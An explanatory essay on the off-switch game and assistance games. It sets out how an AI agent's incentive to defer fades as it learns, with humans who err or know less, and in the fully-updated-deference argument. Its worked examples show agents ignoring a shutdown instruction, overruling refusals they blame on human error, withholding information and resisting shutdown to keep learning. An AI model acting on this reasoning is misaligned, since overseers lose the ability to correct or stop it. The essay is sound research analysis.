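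In the off-switch game, an agent that proposes an action and waits is both asking for permission and leaving the switch where the human can reach it. In practice, an agent can do one without the other. The penalty applies only to asking. Leaving the switch alone doesn't lower the agent's expected reward unless it expects someone to press it by mistake. So the penalty can make an agent stop asking without giving it a reason to resist interruption.

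### Unfamiliar actions

An agent that has stopped asking about familiar actions can start asking again when it meets something new. Suppose that Rob, the assistant who books hotels for Alice, believes a hotel's worth to her depends on whether it is central and whether it allows dogs. θ then consists of the weights she gives to these two features. Rob starts with a standard deviation of 2 for each weight and treats them as independent. He has no idea whether Alice likes dogs, so his mean for that weight is 0.

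After 99 readings about central hotels, again with noise of 2, Rob's standard deviation for that weight is 0.2. If his mean is 1, Δ for an ordinary central hotel is about 0.00000001, and even a tiny fee would stop him from asking. Then he finds a central hotel that allows dogs. His mean is still 1, but the variances of the two weights add to 4.04, so σ is about 2.01 and Δ is 0.40, the same as it was for a central hotel before he had learned anything. Rob therefore has a good reason to ask Alice about this hotel, provided his model of her reward includes dogs.

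The revival is temporary, because about thirteen readings on how Alice feels about dogs would bring Δ back below the fee of 0.01. New features can sustain deference in the long run only if they keep turning up, and it is not obvious that they would.

If the human's reward is fixed, there may be a limit to how often the agent makes mistakes. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers an agent that acts for the same person in a series of tasks. Whenever the agent does worse than she would have done, which the paper calls a surprise, she shows it the right behaviour. The paper proves an upper bound on the total number of surprises that holds whatever tasks come up, even if someone deliberately chooses strange ones.

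Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that tries to maximise its chance of getting through every round without a catastrophe. In each round, it observes a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The agent has no prior over rewards. Instead, it assumes that what the mentor did in one situation would be almost as safe in a similar one. Their algorithm mostly follows the policy that best fits the mentor's past answers, but asks for help when the situation is too far from any relevant earlier query. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same basic rule.

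How long this agent needs its mentor depends on how complicated the mentor's policy is. If the policy belongs to a class that a standard algorithm could learn in a setting without catastrophes, both the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help and its extra risk compared with the mentor go to zero. Plaut and his co-authors want this to happen, and call such an agent "self-sufficient". But they also prove that without such a restriction on the policy, an agent that asks less and less often is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always have avoided one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions and makes the right action in each region independent of the right actions in the others, so the mentor's answer about one region doesn't help the agent in any other.

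Even in the learnable case, the agent's questions can decline very slowly. The algorithm asks about unfamiliar situations, and it also asks at random, with a probability that depends on the number of rounds and on how many numbers are needed to describe a situation. Over a million rounds, that probability is 10% if one number is enough and 72% if ten are needed. The proof relies on these rates, but a practical system might need fewer questions.

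Both papers suggest that the structure of people's values determines whether novelty can keep an agent deferring. The agent will eventually learn enough to handle new cases alone if those values follow from a limited number of principles, but it can never safely stop asking if each new kind of case needs its own judgement. Assistance games are usually closer to the first case, because a fixed θ determines the reward in every situation.

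### When the posterior settles on the truth

Whether the agent's uncertainty disappears altogether is a question about Bayesian learning in general. In 1949, the mathematician Joseph Doob proved that, under broad conditions, a Bayesian learner's posterior closes in on the truth. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, give a version for a list of candidate theories, which may be infinite as long as it is countable. Applied to an assistance game, the conditions are:

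- the prior gives the true θ a probability above zero;
- the agent has the right model of how the human behaves under each θ;
- no two candidates predict exactly the same pattern of behaviour;
- given θ, the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

The agent's probability for the true θ then approaches one as observations accumulate, except in a set of cases with total probability zero.

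If θ can take any value in a continuous range, each single value usually has a prior probability of zero, and the guarantee is weaker. Doob's theorem then covers all true values except possibly a set with prior probability zero. Critics have objected that this set can be very large. For example, a prior that is certain of one value meets the theorem's conditions, but an agent with that prior could never learn any other value. Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, replies that a well-chosen prior makes the exceptions negligible in many practical models, but accepts that the theorem cannot determine whether any particular value is an exception.

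How quickly the agent converges depends on how differently people would behave under each candidate. Bengio and colleagues show that each observation raises the log odds of the true candidate, on average, by the relative entropy between the two predictions. If a person makes the item they prefer nine times in ten, each item typically multiplies the odds by 5.8, so about four items bring the odds to a thousand to one. If they make it only 55% of the time, the factor is 1.02 and it takes about 340 items.

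Some behaviour carries no information. In the building task from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, both shapes start with a single block and the human doesn't care where it goes, so her first move doesn't change the robot's probabilities. What the robot can learn also depends on which situations come up. Rob has 99 readings about central hotels, but no number of these would show him how Alice feels about dogs. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) gives an example in which a theorem like Doob's fails for data collected under varying conditions, and a version that holds if the conditions meet a further requirement.

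An assistant is also unlikely to get independent observations, because its own actions affect what it sees next. Bengio and colleagues prove a weaker result for that case. For any small probability δ, there is a chance of at least 1 − δ that the agent's probability for the truth never drops below δ times its starting value. If δ is 5% and the agent initially gives the truth a probability of 10%, there is at least a 95% chance that this probability never drops below 0.5%. The agent is therefore unlikely to rule out the truth, but it might never settle on it.

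An agent can remain unsure simply because it has stopped looking for evidence, so its uncertainty may not keep a value question open in practice. The agent that stopped asking after eleven readings still saw a 4% chance of harm. Without further evidence, it would keep that doubt indefinitely and go on acting without permission.

### More than one round

In the off-switch game, an agent that switches off gives up only the action it has proposed, because the game is about to end anyway. In a longer game, it also gives up everything it might have done later. Suppose the game has 100 rounds and the agent has two possible actions, *a* and *b*. Each use of *a* is worth −1 to the human and each use of *b* is worth 1, but the agent knows neither value. In this version, the human can tell the agent to switch off but cannot force it to.

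In the first round the agent proposes *a*, and she tells it to switch off. If this were the only round, the agent would lose nothing by complying. But with 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on, do nothing for now and propose *b* in the next round. This is true even if it believes *b* has only a 1% chance of being worth 1 per round and is otherwise harmful, in which case she would refuse it. Staying on then has an expected reward of 0.99, compared with 0 for switching off.

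The agent disobeys because it is uncertain about *b*. If it were sure that *b* was harmful too, it would gain nothing by staying on. In the one-round game, uncertainty about an action gives the agent a reason to let the human stop it. Over many rounds, the agent can have a reason to ignore a shutdown instruction if it is unsure about the alternatives. This disobedience is fairly mild, because the agent does not do *a* and still asks before doing *b*. But most people who wanted the agent off would be alarmed if it took their instruction only as a rejection of *a*.

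The problem arises because the human has only one way to refuse. Giving her a third reply, "wait", solves it in this example. She can use "wait" to reject *a* while leaving the agent free to propose *b*. If she chooses "switch off", the agent can infer that nothing else it might do would benefit her, so it has no reason to stay on.

The solution depends on that inference, which is sound if the human knows the value of everything the agent could still propose and always picks the right reply. But people often turn a machine off because something looks wrong, without considering what else it could do. An agent that knew this would have less reason to treat "switch off" as a judgment on all its options, and might again see a benefit in staying on.

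Results on longer versions of the off-switch game are incomplete. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human communicates a preference, which the robot uses to estimate her utilities before deciding whether to defer. The paper proves that a robot facing a fully rational human never disables its switch, but leaves the consequences of repeated play to future work.

### Why designers cannot simply keep the agent unsure

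If the robot defers less as its uncertainty σ shrinks, a designer might try to keep σ high. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a company that builds a robot for customers it has not met. The company knows from market research how the action's worth varies across customers, and each customer gives the robot a noisy indication of what the action is worth to them. The company could program the robot to treat these indications as less reliable than they are, so that it stays unsure.

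In calculations, raising the robot's uncertainty, σ, strengthened its incentive to wait, but customers got the most value when σ matched the uncertainty that the evidence justified. Raising σ further made the robot less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

An agent has to decide what to propose before the human can approve it. Suppose Rob can propose only one of two hotels. He initially values the first at 0 and the second at 1, each with a standard deviation of 2. He then gets a reading of 3 for the first hotel, from a source whose noise also has a standard deviation of 2. If he weights the reading correctly, his estimate rises to 1.5 and he proposes the first hotel. Including Alice's right to refuse, that proposal is worth about 1.60.

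Suppose his designer has programmed him to believe that the noise has a standard deviation of 10. His estimate for the first hotel rises only to 0.12, so he proposes the second, which is worth about 1.40. He is still very unsure about the first hotel (σ = 1.96) and would let Alice decide about it, but he never suggests it to her.

An agent with exaggerated doubt also learns more slowly from correction, because it treats each of a person's choices as weak evidence even when those choices are quite consistent.

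Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes a fine balance, in which a robot that is too uncertain has a strong incentive to ask but is too inefficient to be useful. A designer who wants the most useful assistant will therefore let the assistant's uncertainty fall as fast as the evidence allows, which will usually reduce its incentive to defer.

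## Deferring to a human who may be mistaken or uninformed

A rational human's answers never make the agent worse off, so although the incentive to defer, Δ, shrinks as the agent learns, it never drops below zero. In the earlier examples, the agent acted alone only when there was a fee for asking. Human error can make it act alone even without a fee, because an agent that is nearly sure an action is good may expect to lose more from mistaken refusals than it gains from justified ones.

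Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. The car has little uncertainty about its task, which is to drive safely to the school. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because a child that young has little idea when stopping would help. They add that the problem is the child's limited reasoning, so the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

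### A human who errs when little is at stake

Most people are better judges than a toddler, and their worst mistakes tend to be about things that matter less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with a noisily rational human, who allows an action worth U with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

The number β measures how error-prone she is. She is rational when β is close to zero, and when it is very large, she presses the switch half the time whatever the action is worth. If β is 0.2, she wrongly stops an action worth 1 about 0.7% of the time and an action worth 0.1 38% of the time.

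Suppose that the agent's belief about U is again a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot the boundary at which the agent stops deferring. Their formula for Δ implies a simple rule, which the paper does not state. Deferring is the best choice only while

β < σ² / (2|μ|)

To see why, take a positive μ and compare an action worth x with one worth −x. The agent thinks the good action is e^(2μx/σ²) times as likely as the bad one. The human is e^(x/β) times as likely to stop the bad action as the good one. Her veto is worth having when her factor is larger, meaning she can tell good actions from bad ones better than the agent already can, and this gives the rule.

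As the agent learns, σ falls, and the human has to make fewer mistakes for the agent to keep deferring. In the earlier example, the agent's belief has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2/√(n + 1) after n readings, so it defers only while β is below 2/(n + 1). If β is 0.2, the agent still defers after eight readings, has no preference after nine, and acts alone after ten, even though asking carries no penalty and the action still has a 5% chance of doing harm. If β were 0.02, the agent would keep deferring for about ten times as long.

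If an agent expects its proposed action to have negative value, it switches itself off when it stops deferring. If the expected value is exactly zero, waiting for the human's decision is always its best option, however erratic the human is.

### How reliable the human has to be

Neth adds a simpler kind of error to his second hotel case, where the range is −10 to 90, booking outright is worth 40 and asking Alice is worth 40.5. He now supposes that her answer is misleading with probability ε, whether or not she would like the hotel. A bad line might garble it, she might have strategic reasons to lie, or she might be deceiving herself about what she wants. Deferring is then worth

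0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This is less than 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%, and Rob then does better to book without asking.

The general condition takes only a few more symbols. Let p be the agent's probability that the action is good, and g the average gain if it is. Let q be the probability that it is bad, and l the average loss. Acting at once is worth pg − ql. Deferring is worth (1 − ε)pg − εql, because the human wrongly stops some good actions and wrongly allows some bad ones. Deferring is better when

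ε < ql / (ql + pg)

The condition applies when the agent's best guess is to act. When gains and losses are equally large, the limit is q, so the agent defers only to a human who is wrong less often than its own best guess. If its best guess is to switch itself off, pg replaces ql in the numerator.

| The agent's belief about the action | ql | pg | Highest error rate at which it defers |
|---|---|---|---|
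| Anything from −40 to 60 | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| Anything from −10 to 90 | 0.5 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| 99% chance of 10, 1% chance of −10 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 99.9% chance of 2, 0.1% chance of −1,000 | 1 | 2 | 33% |

As the agent becomes surer that the action is good, q approaches zero. Unless the possible losses grow to match, the limit on the human's error rate also approaches zero, and any fixed error rate will eventually exceed it. But the last row shows that an agent can be almost certain the action is good and still defer to a very unreliable human, if it recognises a small chance of disaster.

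A designer might try to avoid the problem by making the agent certain that people never mislead it, but Neth replies that this may not be possible, depending on how the agent is trained. He adds that such an agent would be bad at tasks that require an accurate model of people, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy, so developers would be unlikely to use it for anything important.

Wrongly stopping a good action and wrongly allowing a bad one can have very different effects. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* proves that, for any belief about U and any pattern of human mistakes, the agent's best move depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain, the average loss, and the human's chances of deciding correctly when the action is good and when it is bad.

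Suppose Alice refuses 5% of the hotels she would like but never approves a bad one. In the second hotel case, deferring to her is worth 0.95 × 40.5, about 38.5, and booking without asking is worth 40, so Rob books. If she approved every good hotel and half of the bad ones, deferring would be worth 40.25 and Rob would ask. An agent that favours acting will therefore stop deferring to a cautious human sooner than to a careless one, although most people would want the cautious one to supervise it.

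The same paper treats a mistaken human as a rational one who sometimes wants the opposite of what is good for her. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* objects that real people do not try to minimise their own utility. The objection does not change the arithmetic for a single choice between two options, since the wrong option is also the worst one. It matters more when the agent has to learn from a person's choices, because real mistakes are more common when the options are close in value.

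In the signalling-game paper, the agent learns from choices that may include such mistakes. The paper confirms the off-switch paper's result that an agent without any uncertainty never does best by deferring to a fallible human. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deference, but not sufficient. An agent with a wrong estimate and no measure of its own uncertainty would not defer either.

The paper tests this in 1,000 simulations. In each, the agent receives 30 error-prone choices. An agent that kept only its best estimate of the human's utilities, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Three agents that worked with approximate probabilities deferred in some cases, and which approximation they used made little difference.

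*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) maps how an agent's decision to ask for help depends on its belief about which of two games it is playing and on the human's chance of giving the right advice. In one setting, a software agent defends a computer network against an attacker, and a human who has seen the attacker's move can tell the agent which of two moves to make.

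The agent asks whenever it is unsure which move is better if the human is always right, but asking is never better than acting alone if she answers at random. Between these extremes, when results are averaged over all pairs of the simple games studied, the reliability the human needs for the agent to ask rises almost linearly with the agent's confidence. This is roughly what the error-rate condition predicts when gains and losses are about equal.

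A different map covers two agents that are unsure whether their interests conflict. In parts of it, an agent asks more often as the human becomes less reliable. Dable-Heath and colleagues call this counterintuitive and attribute it to the strategic interaction between the agents. This is probably because, when both agents randomise in equilibrium, each must choose probabilities that keep the other indifferent between its options, and those probabilities need not track the quality of the human's advice. A designer who tested each agent alone could miss this effect.

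### Listening without deferring

Neth's example shows the difference between listening to a person and deferring to her. At an error rate of 2%, deferring to Alice is worth 39.68. Hearing her answer while staying free to ignore it is worth 40, the same as booking outright, because Rob would book whatever she said. Good's theorem still holds, since the free information doesn't make Rob worse off, though it doesn't help him either.

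If Alice says no, the probability that she would dislike the hotel rises from 10% to 84%. Rob books it anyway, because he expects to lose only 5 if she dislikes it and gain 45 if she likes it, so booking is still worth about 2.8 on average. Her answer changes his beliefs a great deal but not his action, so in practice the question is no longer open. Neth finds it "cold comfort" that such an agent still has an incentive to listen.

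His other argument is that some agents would rationally turn down free information. One example is an agent that follows risk-weighted expected utility theory, which the philosopher Lara Buchak has defended. If such an agent gives extra weight to its worst outcomes, it also gives extra weight to the danger that an answer will mislead it.

Suppose Rob thinks that a hotel has a 10% chance of being worth 10 to Alice and a 90% chance of being worth −10, and that she answers wrongly 1% of the time. If he asks, there is a 0.9% chance that he books a bad hotel, a 9.9% chance that he books a good one, and otherwise nothing happens. Suppose also that he values a gamble by starting from its worst outcome and multiplying each possible improvement by the square of its probability. Asking is then worth

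−10 + (0.991² × 10) + (0.099² × 10) = −0.08

He would rather do nothing than ask, whereas an ordinary maximiser of expected utility would value asking at 0.9.

In this example, Rob does nothing if he refuses to ask, which makes him less useful but no harder to control. Asking before acting removes some of the worst outcomes as well as some of the best, so an agent that worries about the worst outcomes has, if anything, more reason to ask first. This part of Neth's argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that the agent will be useful than to doubt that humans can control it, at least in a game with one proposed action.

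An agent's doubt about its own reasoning is a greater threat to control. If Rob thinks he might mix up yes and no, the calculation is the same as for a misleading answer. In the second hotel case, he books without asking once the chance of a mix-up exceeds 1.2%. Neth points out that approximately correct updating does not restore the guarantee, because any chance of failure will lead the agent to reject free information in some situation.

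A referee suggested that developers could avoid building agents that are sensitive to risk. Neth accepts that this is reasonable but thinks it would have a drawback, since many people are sensitive to risk and might want their agents to be too.

Neth concludes that anyone trying to prove that agents will defer faces a dilemma. Strong assumptions, such as perfect access to people's preferences, allow interesting proofs but may not hold for real agents, while weaker assumptions cover more agents but prove much less. He allows that some assumptions in between might be realistic and still strong enough for an interesting proof, but doubts that anyone knows enough about future agents to find them.

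The error-rate condition is a modest result of this intermediate kind. It specifies how often the human can be wrong before the agent stops deferring to her. It also partly addresses Neth's worry that a single failure to defer could be catastrophic, because an agent that assigns a small probability to an enormous loss will defer even to a human who is often wrong. But p, q, g and l are all the agent's own estimates, so the condition doesn't protect against a danger that the agent has not recognised.

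### When each side knows different facts

A perfectly rational human can misjudge a proposal if she lacks facts that the agent has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues study this case in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. The human and the agent still share one payoff, but each sees only part of the situation.

In their File Deletion Game, a person wants an agent to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The agent has written code that is equally likely to be old code made for version 1.0 or modern code made for version 2.0, and only the agent knows which. Modern code crashes version 1.0, while old code fails on version 2.0 without doing much damage. Not running the code is worth 0.

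| Her system | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the agent always asks. With version 1.0, the human's average payoff from agreeing is −1, so she refuses. With version 2.0, it is +2, so she agrees. The expected payoff is 1. If the agent instead runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, her answers stay the same and the expected payoff rises to 1.75. This is the highest expected payoff the pair can achieve, so the agent sometimes acts without asking, even though the human never makes a mistake.

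The agent can always defer without loss if it knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't, as in the original off-switch game, or if it can tell her everything it has observed. The agent never needs to defer if the human knows nothing relevant that the agent doesn't, or if she can tell it everything she has observed.

Garber and colleagues show that an agent can defer less when its human knows more. In their example, a variant of the game, the operating system comes in versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. When the person knows only the first digit, the agent does best to ask before running either type of code. When she knows the full version number, it does best to run one type without asking. Her extra knowledge makes a better joint plan possible, in which a request for permission also tells her which code the agent has. They also give cases in which an agent defers less when it knows less itself,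 or when it can send the human more messages.

The results leave open whether such cases are common outside constructed examples. Most of the results hold even when the human infers nothing from the agent's request. But extra information can lower such a human's payoff, so an agent might have a reason to keep her less informed.

Differences in knowledge can also give an agent a reason to defer that has nothing to do with values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent that knew the human's utility function exactly might still lack some crucial fact and choose an action that the human knows to be disastrous. It would then have reason to let the human stop it. The agent would be deferring on a question of fact, with no uncertainty left about what the human values.

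### Whose prior decides that the human is mistaken

An obvious reply is that an agent may be right to overrule a mistaken human. Few people would want the toddler to stop the car on a motorway, and in the File Deletion Game the person is better off, on average, when the agent doesn't ask about old code. A referee made this point to Neth, and Milli and colleagues also argue against always obeying an irrational human.

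Neth agrees that Rob is acting rationally, given Rob's beliefs. Neth thinks the behaviour also looks acceptable from outside if Rob's prior is reasonable, but can look very bad if the prior is strange.

Suppose Alice's answers are wrong 2% of the time, and she refuses a hotel that would be worth −5 to her. If Rob started with the range from −40 to 60, her refusal lowers his expected value of booking from 10 to −18.5, and he obeys. If he started with the range from −10 to 90, her refusal lowers the expected value from 40 to 2.8, and he books the hotel anyway. Alice and her answer are the same in both cases, so Rob's prior alone determines whether he treats her refusal as a correction or as a mistake.

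The more confident an agent is, the more likely it is to blame a refusal on human error. With the second range, Rob thinks there is a 2% chance that Alice will mislead him before he asks her. After she says no, he thinks there is a 16% chance that she has misled him. If he had started out 99% sure that she would like the hotel, he would put that chance at 67%. Correction therefore works least well when the agent is most confident, including when it is wrong.

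Alice could repeat her refusal. If Rob treats her mistakes as independent, a second refusal lowers his probability that she would like the hotel to less than half a percent, and he defers to her. But he would have to listen to her again before booking. Repetition would also have little effect on his estimate if he thinks her refusals have one lasting cause, such as self-deception or very young age.

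The toddler example is persuasive because adults already agree that the child cannot judge the car's driving. They can check the car's reasoning, and they could give a parent the switch. Neth takes a higher-stakes case from Russell, in which an agent plans to stop climate change by a method that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the agent is confident enough in its plan and doubts people's answers enough, it goes ahead without asking. Unlike the car, it then overrules everyone who could have checked whether the people were mistaken.

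An agent can also misjudge people because its model leaves out a reasonable way of choosing. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, discuss the comparisons that developers use to train language models, in which a person has to pick the better of two answers. She may find the two incomparable, meaning she thinks neither is better but doesn't think they are equally good. If she has to choose anyway, she may pick at random and reverse her choice another day.

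Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person who can't rank some of her options appears irrational to an agent that assumes she can rank every pair, so the agent has less reason to defer to her. They propose dropping that assumption. An agent that kept it might learn to discount people's answers to difficult questions of value, where they probably have the most trouble ranking the options.

According to Neth, the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying people's preferences correctly, but once answers can mislead, designers have to get the prior right, which is presumably just as hard. This may be slightly too pessimistic. A designer can write a prior that leaves real doubt about whether Alice would like a hotel without knowing what she wants, and with the range from −40 to 60, Rob would still defer to her at an error rate of up to 31%.

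The signalling-game paper suggests looking for priors that favour deferring, especially for high-stakes decisions. It also concedes that its assumption that both sides know the prior is unlikely to hold in practice. Even a well-chosen prior would only describe the agent's initial beliefs. Each observation that makes the agent surer of an action lowers the human error rate it will accept, so it can stop deferring to a person whose error rate hasn't changed.

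## The argument that a fully updated agent has no reason to defer

Alice's answer about a hotel matters to Rob because he has no better way to find out whether she would like it. If he could learn this from her past bookings, he would have less reason to let her decide. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* generalises this into an argument that uncertainty about reward cannot keep a capable agent correctable. Arbital was a website of explanatory articles, many about how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Scott Alexander's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) presents the article as a reply from AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI).

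A fully updated agent has taken in all the evidence about human reward that it thinks worth gathering. The argument about such an agent has five premises:

1. The agent accepts shutdown only because people know something about its reward that it does not.
2. It may be able to learn this while staying on.
3. If no evidence can settle a remaining doubt, the agent acts on the average of the possibilities.
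4. An agent that foresees how it will act after learning has a reason to protect that future now.
5. For any prior that people know how to write today, the agent's final estimate would be far from what people value.

The first four premises imply that a capable agent will refuse to be shut down, possibly from the start. The fifth implies that people would have good reason to want it shut down.

### Why the agent might accept shutdown

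The article begins with the case for uncertainty. An agent assigns equal probability to three candidate reward functions, R₁, R₂ and R₃, and no outcome is nearly the best under all three. It comes to favour R₁ and starts acting on it, but then sees its programmers approaching the off-switch. If it believes they know which candidate is correct, it concludes that R₁ is wrong and assigns a probability of one half to each of R₂ and R₃.

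It can now carry on with R₁, switch to R₂, switch to R₃, pursue the best compromise between R₂ and R₃, or shut down and leave people to pursue whatever they value. Shutdown is the best of these five options when

½R₂(c) + ½R₃(c) < ½R₂(h₂) + ½R₃(h₃)

Here c is the outcome of the best compromise, h₂ is what people would bring about on their own if R₂ were correct, and h₃ is what they would bring about if R₃ were correct. The left side has the same outcome twice because the agent must act without knowing which candidate is right, while the right side has two outcomes because people would act differently in each case. The agent may therefore prefer to leave matters to people even if they are much less capable than it is and their values differ somewhat from its candidates.

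The next table is an example with invented values, where 1 is the best the agent could do if it knew the correct candidate. The last row is an option missing from the list above.

| Option | If R₂ is correct | If R₃ is correct | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on with R₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch to R₂ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Switch to R₃ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Compromise | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shut down | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
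| Stay on, learn, then act | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Without the last row, the agent shuts down. This result depends on how many candidates there are and how much they conflict. Arbital notes that if the only possibilities were paperclips and staples, a universe filled half with each would probably beat anything people would plausibly do. If people would achieve only 0.01, the agent would choose the compromise. But a realistic prior would have far more than two candidates. With n equally likely candidates that conflict completely, splitting the effort evenly is worth 1/n, so 0.01 beats the compromise once n exceeds 100.

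### Learning while staying on

The objection rests on the option in the last row of the table. The agent avoids being shut down, gathers as much evidence as it can, and then acts on what it has learned. This option's value in the example is 0.95, which allows for delay and a few mistakes.

The agent doesn't need to be nearly so good at learning. If its evidence identifies the right candidate with probability r, learning and then acting is worth r in this example, which is better than shutting down whenever r is above 0.6.

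Astral Codex Ten compares an uncertain agent to a servant whose employer has written down her goals and locked them in a safe deposit box. The servant has to guess what the goals are, so it listens when she says it has guessed wrong. In this analogy, a servant that could get into the box would no longer need her corrections.

In the off-switch game, the human's decision about the switch is the agent's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this in their conclusion and write that, with other sources, the agent may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide whether to act.

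Suppose that in the first hotel case, where the booking is worth anything from −40 to 60, Alice's answer is wrong 5% of the time. Deferring to her is then worth 16.7. Suppose Rob could also predict whether she would like the hotel from her old messages, and would be wrong only 1% of the time. Relying on the messages is worth 17.74, so he prefers them to her answer. He could read the messages first and then ask her as well, but if they suggest that she would like the hotel, he gains from asking only if her error rate is below about 0.45%. The messages weaken his reason to defer because Alice is fallible. If she never made a mistake, he would still do best to let her decide.

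A designer might try to prevent this by making the agent believe that it cannot learn which candidate is correct. Arbital argues that this defeats the purpose, because shutdown would no longer be the best option. In the table, shutdown beats the compromise because people would do different things depending on whether R₂ or R₃ is correct, but then the agent can learn from watching them. If people would do the same thing in both cases, the agent would learn nothing from watching them, but it could do that thing itself, and probably do it better.

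This dilemma is persuasive when the agent can watch people closely and copy or improve on what they do. It is less persuasive when the agent is weaker, because such an agent might recognise that people know something without being able to learn it from them.

### Doubt that no evidence can settle

An agent may run out of useful evidence while it is still unsure of its reward. It then acts on the average of the reward functions it still considers possible. That average is in effect a fixed objective, and it depends partly on the agent's prior.

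Behaviour does not determine a unique reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the set of all reward functions under which an observed policy is optimal. This set always includes a reward of zero for everything (The Gradient, *Learning from humans*), because every policy is equally good under that reward.

Some of this ambiguity never affects what an agent should do. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The best policy also stays the same if the agent gains 5 extra points whenever it enters a room and loses 5 whenever it leaves, with a small adjustment for discounting, because the extra points cancel out and don't change how plans compare. An agent unsure whether its reward included those points could ignore the question without doing any worse.

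Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts, Russell and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which ambiguities about the reward remain after unlimited data of various kinds. If the data come from a noisily rational person and the learner models her correctly, the remaining ambiguities never change the best policy as long as the environment stays the same.

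But they can matter once the environment changes. Suppose a travel website has a "surprise me" button that sends Alice to the seaside or the mountains with equal probability, and she cannot choose between them. Her behaviour shows that she values a surprise trip at 5. She might value the seaside at 10 and the mountains at 0, or the other way round, and Rob does not need to know which. If the website then changes so that the button always sends her to the seaside, pressing it is worth either 10 or 0, and all her past choices fit both. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that where actions have different consequences in the new environment, the learned reward can be almost anything. The result assumes that reward can depend on where an action leads, as it does for Alice.

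This is a serious problem for a system that settles on one reward function and then applies it elsewhere. But an agent with a full posterior would still give both possibilities some probability, so it would see that the change to the website matters and have a reason to ask Alice. This kind of ambiguity can lead the agent to defer again, as the hotel that allowed dogs did.

But the agent may be able to resolve the ambiguity without asking. Seeing Alice choose once between the seaside and the mountains would be enough. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that, for people who choose with a certain kind of randomness, behaviour in sufficiently different environments can identify the reward up to a constant. So can watching the person make similar choices under two discount factors, that is, when the future counts for more and when it counts for less. An agent that could arrange such situations would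 have another reason to stay on.

People's mistakes can even help an agent learn their preferences. Skalse and colleagues also consider comparisons, in which a person says which of two courses of events she prefers. If she never makes a mistake, her answers reveal only the order of her preferences. For example, the agent could learn that she prefers the seaside to the city and the city to the mountains, but not whether she would give up a guaranteed trip to the city for an equal chance of the seaside or the mountains. If she makes more mistakes when the options are close in value, how often she picks each one also reveals how strongly she prefers it. This works only if the agent knows exactly how her mistakes depend on the difference in value.

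In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study what happens when the agent doesn't know this. Suppose Alice always books central hotels. She may like central hotels and choose well, dislike them and reliably choose what she likes least, or have no preferences and book from habit. Each explanation combines a reward function with a planner, the paper's term for whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, and all three predict her bookings perfectly.

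Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that behaviour. More observation cannot help, because this holds even when the agent can predict everything the person will do. They also cite a theorem implying that, whatever the agent then does, its regret (the shortfall from the best achievable result) under some possible reward is at least half the worst possible regret.

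Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, does not solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A programmer needs only to reverse the sign of Alice's reward, and have the planner reverse it again, to turn the sensible account of her into the one where she always picks what she likes least. The two accounts are therefore about equally complex. The blind-habit account is among the simplest, because it is little more than a description of what she does.

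A realistic account of human choice would have to include much more. In one experiment the paper cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include the size of this effect and the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that any reasonable account is more complex than the absurd ones, but they offer this as a conjecture.

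The sensible and reversed accounts of Alice show how averaging can settle a question that evidence cannot. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 60% to a reward R and 40% to its opposite, −R, and no behaviour can tell them apart. The average is 0.2R, so the agent acts as if it were certain of R. If the probabilities were swapped, it would act as if it were certain of −R. A modest difference in the prior therefore determines what the agent does, and no evidence can correct it.

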